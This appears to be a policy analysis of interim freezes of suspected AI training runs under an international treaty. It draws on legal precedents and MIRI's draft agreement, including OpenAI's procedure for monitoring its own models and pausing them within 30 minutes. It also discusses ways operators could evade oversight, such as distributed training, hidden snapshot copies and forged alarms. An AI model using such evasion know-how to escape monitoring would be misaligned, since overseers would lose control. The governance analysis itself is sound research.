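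One way to stop a suspect from training large new models during the review, while letting it run existing ones, is to slow the connections between its chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. They intend it for pausing all training above a threshold, but it could also stop a single suspect. They acknowledge that such hardware isn't ready, so an early treaty would have to rely on the operator obeying an order while an inspector watched.

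Companies already halt some of their AI work while the rest continues. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in 2026 but continued smaller runs and other research, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Salesforce sells software that can halt a single AI agent, one of its sessions or a whole company account (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

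Training is fairly easy to interrupt because developers regularly save snapshots of the model and can resume from the latest one. But an operator could also send a snapshot to another data centre and continue training there, so a freeze has to stop the chips and keep snapshots from leaving the data centre. Cutting the power would be a mistake because it would erase the chips' working memory, which might be the best evidence of what they were doing.

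### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind that the company introduced for its own models that August. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

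If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to prove a breach before pausing it.

The procedure could take an hour from detection to pause. In that time 100,000 H100s would use up about 14% of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so people could carry out a short check before freezing even a very large cluster. On these numbers, letting software order the freeze makes sense only for clusters of around a million chips, which would pass the limit within the hour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal for the company's own systems, and also mentions clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting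 it.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches, though OpenAI adds that the figure varies a lot between tasks. Treaty reviewers would also lack some of the advantages of OpenAI's staff, who can read the company's logs and question the people running the experiment. Foreign reviewers could rarely rule out a violation in half an hour, so under the same default most alarms they received would lead to a freeze. However, OpenAI's staff may want their company's run to continue, a conflict of interest that independent reviewers would not have.

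### The price of a mistake

A five-day freeze of 100,000 H100 chips wastes 12 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and was advertised at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lost time is therefore worth $33 million at the transaction price and $42 million at the advertised price. For 1,000 chips, the loss is about $330,000 at the transaction price. The same freeze would lose $114 million on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

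A freeze costs less than the chips' rental price if the chips can do other work in the meantime, and idle chips also use less electricity. It costs more if customers leave or a product misses its launch.

In the hypothetical treaty described earlier, there are about 41 false alarms for every true one. Freezing 100,000 H100s after every alarm would therefore waste about $1.3 billion for each real violation it interrupted. If technical staff first checked each alarm before ordering a freeze, that waste would fall to about $75 million. Someone who fears a catastrophe might be willing to pay either amount, but the check makes a freeze much easier to justify to everyone else.

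Compensating innocent owners would be affordable if all members shared the cost. In the invented treaty, freezing a cluster for five days after each of the 73 false alarms would take up 365 of the year's 730,000 cluster-days. If false alarms affected large and small clusters equally often, a levy of 0.05% on the rental value of every chip would cover the losses.

Alternatively, the accuser could pay. Many national courts require a party that wants an injunction to promise to cover the other side's losses if its case fails. That discourages frivolous requests, but governments already hesitate to accuse one another under the chemical weapons treaty, and the prospect of a $33 million bill would make them more reluctant. A shared fund could pay when a machine alarm triggered the freeze, since there would be no accuser to charge. A government could pay if it had demanded the freeze on evidence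 it knew was false.

### What courts do before they know who is right

Courts regularly have to restrain someone before they can decide a case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does this through provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect the rights in dispute until it gives judgment. The applicant has to show that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that the order would protect them. There must also be an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the judgment. The applicant doesn't have to prove it will win.

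These conditions would suit an interim freeze well. Reviewers would ask whether the treaty covers the suspected activity, whether the evidence is credible, and whether the freeze is limited to that activity. The time-left formula would help them judge urgency. If the review needed only five days, a new run on 1,000 chips would not be urgent enough to freeze, and the chips could keep running.

Baripedia's *Provisional measures*, a set of lecture notes, describes a second purpose of such measures, which is to calm a dispute before it escalates and becomes harder to settle. A freeze might do the same between rival states, because a government that can verify that the suspected run has stopped has less reason to start its own.

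For decades it was unclear whether states had to obey these orders. *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) traces part of the doubt to the weak wording of the court's founding statute, which gives the court the power to "indicate" measures and later calls them "suggested". *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) reports that states often ignored the orders, including in the dispute over the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran in 1979.

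The court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom an Arizona court had sentenced to death for murder. A treaty required the American authorities to tell the brothers that they could contact the German consulate, but the authorities had failed to do so. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the court on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution. The next day, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution, but Arizona went ahead within hours. In June 2001, the court ruled by thirteen votes to two in ICJ's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001) that the United States had broken a binding order.

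The court had acted in a day and still failed to prevent an irreversible act, partly because Germany applied late, although its consulate had known about the case since 1992. A treaty should state that a freeze is binding, so that nobody has to litigate the question afterwards. It also needs someone who can carry out the order. The judges in The Hague had no control over a prison in Arizona, but an authority that issues operating licences or controls the connections between chips could stop a run itself.

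### Who orders a freeze and what ends it

For the largest clusters, somebody already on duty has to order the freeze. Even the 12 hours the chemical weapons council gets to stop an inspection would be too long for a 100,000-chip cluster. One option is to let two officials from different countries jointly order a five-day freeze after a short first check. Requiring both signatures would make it harder for one government to order a freeze through an official it controlled, but if the two disagreed, the chips could keep running.

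After five days the freeze should lapse unless a review panel votes to extend it. Without an expiry date, a deadlocked panel would make the freeze permanent. But if the date is fixed, a guilty operator can refuse to answer questions and wait for the freeze to end. The treaty could solve this by pausing the five-day count whenever the operator denies access, but not when the reviewers are slow.

The panel should also be able to end a freeze early. If inspectors confirmed the operator's explanation by re-running part of the work, the panel would not need to wait for a formal finding. The chips could also restart if the owner offered enough security, as shipowners do to release an arrested ship.

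### How detained ships get released

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state detain a foreign ship that it suspects of illegal fishing in its waters. The state must release the ship promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it doesn't, the country where the ship is registered can apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), normally ten days after the detention.

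ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews* explains that the tribunal gives these cases priority. It schedules a hearing within 15 days, usually gives each side a day to speak, and delivers its judgment within 14 days of the hearing. If the application succeeds, the tribunal sets the amount and form of the bond. It can move this fast because it doesn't decide whether the ship fished illegally. In a 2004 case, it set a bond of about €309,000 for a ship that Guinea-Bissau had detained.

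The system doesn't always get ships released promptly, or at all. Guinea once took 80 days to release a ship after a bond was posted. The tribunal didn't consider this prompt, but it attributed the delay partly to problems such as translation and found no breach. In 2007 the tribunal accepted that it could no longer order a ship's release because Russia had already confiscated the ship. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its hardware destroyed chips before a review ended, since there would be no chips left to release.

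A bond suits fishing because the likely penalty is a fine, which the bond secures. It would be much weaker security against a forbidden training run, because a government that expected a military advantage might willingly forfeit the money to get the model. A data centre's owner should instead offer measures that keep the run from being finished, such as depositing the latest snapshot of the model with a neutral custodian, deleting other copies and accepting slow connections between the chips. The owner could then use the chips for other work within days. Inspectors would still have to check for hidden copies, and there is no good way to prove that an operator has kept none.

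### The clocks compared

The table shows how much computing could take place while each procedure runs, as a multiple of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

| Procedure | Time | With 100,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff rule out a false alarm or pause | 30 minutes | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| Chemical weapons council can stop an inspection | 12 hours | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| World court's order in the LaGrand case | About 1 day | 3.4 | 0.03 |
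| Suspected state explains itself under a draft AI agreement | 5 days | 17 | 0.17 |
| UN sanctions on Iran return after a complaint | 30 days | 100 | 1 |
| Sea tribunal rules on releasing a ship | About 1 month | 100 | 1 |
| Trade panel reports on American tax credits | 16 months | 1,700 | 17 |

These procedures do different things, and a trade panel has far more to decide than an on-call staff member. But without a freeze, the large cluster would reach the limit before any of the procedures between governments in the table finished. For a small cluster, most of them would finish before the limit or at about the same time. A treaty could therefore send small cases through ordinary consultation and keep freezes for cases where the review would take longer than the time left.

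### Whether a freeze is a penalty by another name

An owner whose chips have stopped may see little difference between a freeze and a penalty. In the invented treaty, most owners whose chips were frozen would be innocent, even after a first check. Compensation covers the lost rent but can't return the lost time, which may matter more to a company racing a competitor. If the cluster does military work during a crisis, no payment would make up for the interruption.

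Letting the chips run during review can also do harm, because a guilty operator could finish the run and copy the model. With a large cluster, reviewers have to choose which side bears the risk of a mistake while they work. Compensating an operator for a few idle days seems much easier than undoing a completed forbidden run.

The objection gets stronger as the freeze gets longer. A 90-day freeze would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $590 million at the October price. An accuser with a weak case might also prefer a long freeze to a ruling, because the accuser would get the halt without winning the vote. One remedy is to require as many votes to extend a freeze beyond 30 days as to impose a penalty, which would be five on the nine-member panel described earlier. A guilty state's allies might then end the freeze too early, but they could have blocked the penalty with the same votes.

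### False alarms as a weapon

A rival could use false alarms to stop a competitor's training run as well as to provoke an inspection. One five-day freeze a month would remove 60 days of computing a year, about a sixth of the total. The attacker would spend almost nothing, and the compensation fund would cover the victim's rent. Fully automatic freezes would be the most vulnerable, because anyone who could forge the right signal could stop a run without convincing a person.

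Reviewers could require alarms from two independent sensors, such as a power meter and a tap on the cables between chips, before ordering a freeze. If an attacker has a 10% chance of faking each alarm, the chance of faking both is 1%. But if each sensor detects 90% of real violations, only 81% will set off both alarms, assuming the sensors' failures are independent. The second sensor might be more useful for deciding how long a freeze lasts. A single alarm could lead to a halt of a few hours, and a confirmed one to the full five days.

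Limiting the number of freezes at each site would be risky. If a treaty allowed only three a year, an operator planning to cheat could set off three false alarms at its own data centre, collect the compensation, and then start the forbidden run. Reviewers would also have learned to distrust alarms from that site.

A better response to repeated false alarms would be to replace the sensors and keep inspectors at the site until the alarms stopped. The inspectors could check for tampering and examine each new alarm within hours, so an innocent owner would lose less time and a guilty one would find it harder to set off false alarms again. The inspectors would also see more of the owner's secrets, so the owner should help choose them. If the two sides can't agree, neutral countries should supply the inspectors.

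## How draft AI agreements handle a suspected violation

The fullest published draft of an AI agreement comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft uses the chemical weapons treaty's dispute procedure with shorter deadlines. It also lets a government attack a rival's data centre before anyone has ruled on whether a violation took place.

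### Fifteen members or two

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. That November, four MIRI researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

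Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any set of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Governments must update their registers at least every 90 days.

The two versions differ mainly in who decides. In the book version, a 15-member Executive Council governs the agreement. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a majority. In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China, though others could join later. Both must agree before the council can act, and either can veto the technical body that does the monitoring.

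The researchers chose the smaller council because no agreement would work without these two countries, and because fewer members can change the rules faster. They also expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their own security. A government would be harder to persuade to join if other states could outvote it on whether foreign inspectors enter its data centres.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but the council may have only two members, the accuser and the accused, in which case neither vote would be neutral.

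### From complaint to ruling

Article XI, on disputes, is nearly identical in both versions. A government with a concern about another government notifies that government and informs the council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for an explanation, but the researchers halved that because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

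If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can ask the council to adjudicate. The council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violating state surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include military force.

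Neither version sets a deadline for the council to rule after the explanation, or a default outcome if it never rules. The book version calls for a vote if members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, but this rule appears in a passage about technical changes, such as new FLOP limits, and may not apply to disputes.

Another weakness is that the council can require extra monitoring under Article XI only after it has found a violation, though weak evidence could justify such a mild measure. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) described a more gradual approach. Governments would step up inspections when they had "a little bit of evidence", then turn to sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, and destroy AI infrastructure only as a last resort. Article VII lets the technical body update its monitoring methods, so it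 could do some of this extra monitoring, but only at registered sites.

Article XI also starts from a government's complaint rather than an automated alarm. A government must therefore be willing to accuse another, and reluctance to do so may be why no government has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Article X, on inspections, lets the council consider an inspection based on analysis by the technical body's information division, which receives monitoring data, national intelligence and whistleblowers' reports. An alarm could therefore reach the council without any government making an accusation. The council would still have to approve the inspection, and neither version describes a first check.

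### Inspections within a day

Once the council calls for a challenge inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These rules are much stricter than those in the chemical weapons treaty and would make it harder to carry a model out on a storage drive, but they do not cover sending the model out over a network.

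A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, but the MIRI council has to vote to start one, which takes eight of 15 votes in the book version and the agreement of both members in the November version. The accused and the accuser must also both approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the draft does not specify whether a state could reject someone on the list after the council had called an inspection.

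Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the invented treaty with about 75 alarms a year, a country with half the world's clusters would have about 37, more than the limit allows inspectors to check. A first check would leave only two or three cases, well within the limit. But a state planning to cheat could provoke inspections of innocent sites until it had used up the year's allowance. In the November version, the council could not raise the limit if that state was a member and objected.

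### Stopping chips before a ruling

The draft has no interim freeze for disputes, though two other provisions could work like one. One is in Article IV, which lets the technical body pause a monitored training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. There is no hearing, time limit or compensation.

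This power applies to models that look dangerous, not to missing chip-hours, and monitors cannot spot such a model in an undeclared run. In the November version, the United States or China could also use its general veto over the technical body to cancel a pause of its own run. However, inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored run in writing before it starts, so each government has an earlier chance to stop the other's. In the book version, by contrast, a run can go ahead if the agency hasn't responded after 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but member governments can appeal against excessive delays.

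Article VII could allow chips to be shut down on weaker evidence. If the technical body decides that it can't be sufficiently sure what some hardware is doing, the operator must switch it off, and inspectors or other approved methods must verify that it stays off. This puts the burden on the operator, who can lose the use of the chips without anyone proving a violation. For the data centre with 8.6 million unexplained chip-hours, the rule could keep the chips off during the review. But the draft doesn't define sufficient assurance, and a cautious technical body could shut down many compliant data centres.

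### Force first, review afterwards

Article XII lets any member take protective actions if it has credible evidence that a state or group is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the main limits, or is about to. The member can sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

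An attack is the most destructive response and receives the least review. It does not require a finding by the council, which reviews it only afterwards. If the council judges that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the measures in Article XI against the attacker. In the November version, an attacker with a council seat could block that judgment.

Evidence of an oversized training run is enough to justify action, because the draft defines any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A hidden cluster alone is more ambiguous, because it breaks the registration rule but its owner may have been using it for weather forecasts. Under Article XII, each government would decide for itself whether such a cluster was credible evidence of a forbidden run.

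The researchers argue that states would act in self-defence whatever the text allowed, so writing that power into the agreement strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to limit abuse. They hope the Article XI procedure is "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings", but admit that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its security.

Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous, and a promise not to treat it as a provocation would do little to prevent escalation.

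### A hidden cluster in China

Suppose heat sensors and electricity records suggest there are 10,000 H100s in an unregistered warehouse in China, and the United States suspects a forbidden training run. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw seven megawatts. The researchers think intelligence services could probably find a site of this size. The procedure would be the same if China suspected a warehouse in the United States.

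| Step | Book version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | Any member | Any member |
| Explain the warehouse | China, within five days | China, within five days |
| Approve an inspection | Eight of 15 votes | China must agree |
| Choose the inspectors | China must approve them | China must approve them |
| Find a violation | Majority vote | China must agree |
| Impose penalties | Majority vote | China must agree |
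| Take protective actions | No vote needed | No vote needed |

In the November version, China might learn of a suspected violation before anyone complained. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, so both would learn of an alarm from its own sensors at the same time. If the evidence came from American satellites, the United States could keep it secret until it was ready to complain.

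China could reply on the fifth day that the warehouse is a weather-forecasting centre for its armed forces, then refuse a US request for an inspection to protect military secrets. The review could go no further, because China can also block a finding and any penalty, and can veto the technical body. The procedure would then resemble the Standing Consultative Commission with a five-day deadline for replies. The United States could impose its own sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, where China also has a veto. Its only other option under the agreement would be Article XII.

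The United States might not wait that long. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would pass the training limit in 2.9 days. The researchers estimate about 28 hours, assuming lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips. The cluster could therefore finish a forbidden run before China had to acknowledge the complaint, and the United States could invoke the emergency exception on the first day.

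In the book version, the United States would have a much better alternative. Article X doesn't require a government to ask for an explanation first, so the council could vote on an inspection immediately. If eight members agreed, inspectors could enter 24 hours later. China could vote on the inspection but not veto it. If four members reliably supported the United States and five supported China, the United States would need the votes of four of the six neutral members.

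In the book version, however, the council can't decide anything unless two-thirds of its members take part. If China and five friendly members stayed away, the other nine could not order an inspection even if they all agreed. The council could close this loophole by counting absent members as abstaining.

The text is also unclear about how many votes a finding of violation needs. An inspection requires a majority of the whole council, but a finding requires only "a majority". If this means a majority of those voting, six of ten members present could find China in violation, although eight would be needed to approve the inspection. A finding can lead to sanctions or a recommendation of force, so it should need at least as many votes as an inspection.

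Both versions give China a way to resolve the matter without admitting to cheating. A government that discovers an oversized run must report it and stop it. The researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the warehouse might belong to a company that Beijing knew nothing about. Beijing could say that it had just discovered the cluster, halt the run and register the chips. The United States would still want inspectors to look for copies of the model, but both countries would be much better off than after an air strike.

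### Adding a neutral vote

Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accuser and the accused can't vote on whether to stop an inspection. Neither version of the MIRI draft has a similar rule. It would be easy to add one to the book version, because 13 members would still be left to decide. In the November version, excluding both parties would leave nobody to decide, and if only the accused stepped aside, the accuser would be judging its own complaint.

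The Director-General, who runs the technical body, could cast the missing vote. The United States and China would have to agree on the appointment, and apparently neither could dismiss the Director-General alone. In both versions, the Director-General can already change the FLOP limits for 30 days without approval if delay would be dangerous. The agreement could also let the Director-General order an inspection or a five-day freeze, which would go ahead unless both governments objected.

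The two governments would then give up some of the control that made the smaller council attractive to them. They could also pressure the Director-General, whose four-year term they can renew once. If they couldn't agree on a successor, the post might stay vacant, as seats on the WTO's appeal court have. A rule letting a deputy take over would reduce that risk.

### Mutual shut-off switches

In their notes on Article XV, which covers withdrawal, the researchers suggest options for governments that want to make leaving the agreement harder. The United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's registered clusters, allowing either government to permanently disable the other's chips. The researchers also mention operating licences that need several countries' approval, and moving data centres to third countries that could seize them. The draft itself includes none of these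 measures.

The switches would be a poor response to a suspected violation. They couldn't disable the Chinese warehouse, because nobody had registered it. Washington could disable only the registered clusters, which might have followed every rule, and Beijing could do the same in return.

The threat of retaliation might discourage both governments from using the switches, but it would favour a government that cheated. A state with a large hidden cluster could shut off its rival's registered chips, accept the loss of its own and continue with the hidden ones. The rival could also use its switches because of a false alarm, and no later ruling would restore the chips.

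A reversible switch would be more useful. If it stopped chips for five days and required a second signature from the Director-General, it could enforce an interim freeze at a registered site. A thief who stole one government's key could not trigger the switch with that key alone. However, it would deter withdrawal less, because a state could wait five days and restart its chips unless the agreement allowed a longer shutdown after notice of withdrawal.

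### Agreeing on consequences in advance

Daley's 2026 proposal for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences is less detailed than the MIRI draft. It sets no deadlines or voting rules, and Daley acknowledges that cryptography can't determine whom governments will trust to judge ambiguous evidence. But it has the clear advantage that parties would agree on breaches and consequences beforehand, whereas Article XI of the MIRI draft lists possible penalties without connecting them to particular breaches.

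In the warehouse case, a schedule could require an inspection within a day if the state failed to register a cluster, suspension of its access to foreign markets for AI services if it turned inspectors away, and loss of the chips if a forbidden run was confirmed. The council would need to decide only what had happened. Under the November version, China could still block that decision, unless the schedule made the early steps automatic.

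Mild consequences suit Daley's agreement better than MIRI's because Daley's allows training runs of any size if they are declared and monitored. A state that hid a run could correct much of the breach by opening it to monitoring. The MIRI researchers think a large enough run could lead to human extinction, so they would see little value in suspending a state's market access while the run continued.

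The proposals also differ on what the monitors should share. Daley wants each monitoring channel to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying. The MIRI researchers would give the United States and China all of the technical body's data because they expect each country to insist on its own analysis. Sharing all the data could make an alarm more credible, but China might accept fewer sensors if every reading went to the United States. Daley describes a possible cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubts, and the doubts lead to demands for more access.

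Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust, or one with security clearance, should test monitoring methods against threats agreed in advance. It could keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. His main aim is to make it harder for opponents of an agreement to exaggerate technical doubts. The results would also help reviewers. For example, if tests had shown how often a weather-forecasting centre gives heat readings like a training cluster's, the council could estimate how likely the alarm was to be false.

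### Objections to the draft

MIRI answers the common objection that members would cheat in secret by arguing that the agreement would make large secret projects harder and that few people know how to build the most advanced models. The November version puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 5,000 and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher concedes that the United States and China might each divert some chips and scientists to a secret project before monitoring began, and that this would be hard to rule out. If AI systems did most of the research, there would also be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

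A cheat might instead spread a training run across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the training limit. A hundred such groups could reach it in about a week if they worked together without losing speed, which is difficult over slow connections. Linking the sites would be illegal, but each one alone would be small enough to escape registration. Even if the council knew every address, it could visit only a fifth of them in a year under the limit of 20 challenge inspections.

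Other critics point to countries that refuse to join. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter those countries' projects. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why the agreement's council has vetoes instead of judges, but it offers little guidance when the suspected threat comes from one of the two leading allies.

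Some commenters on the draft doubted that a superpower would sign away power it might never get back, and one reported that similar agreements often broke down in war games. The researchers replied that they imagine leaders who are already very worried about superintelligence and want continued access to AI chips, though they had little confidence in their specific withdrawal terms. Leaders that worried might well sign, but they would also be less willing to wait five days for an explanation while a rival's hidden cluster kept running.
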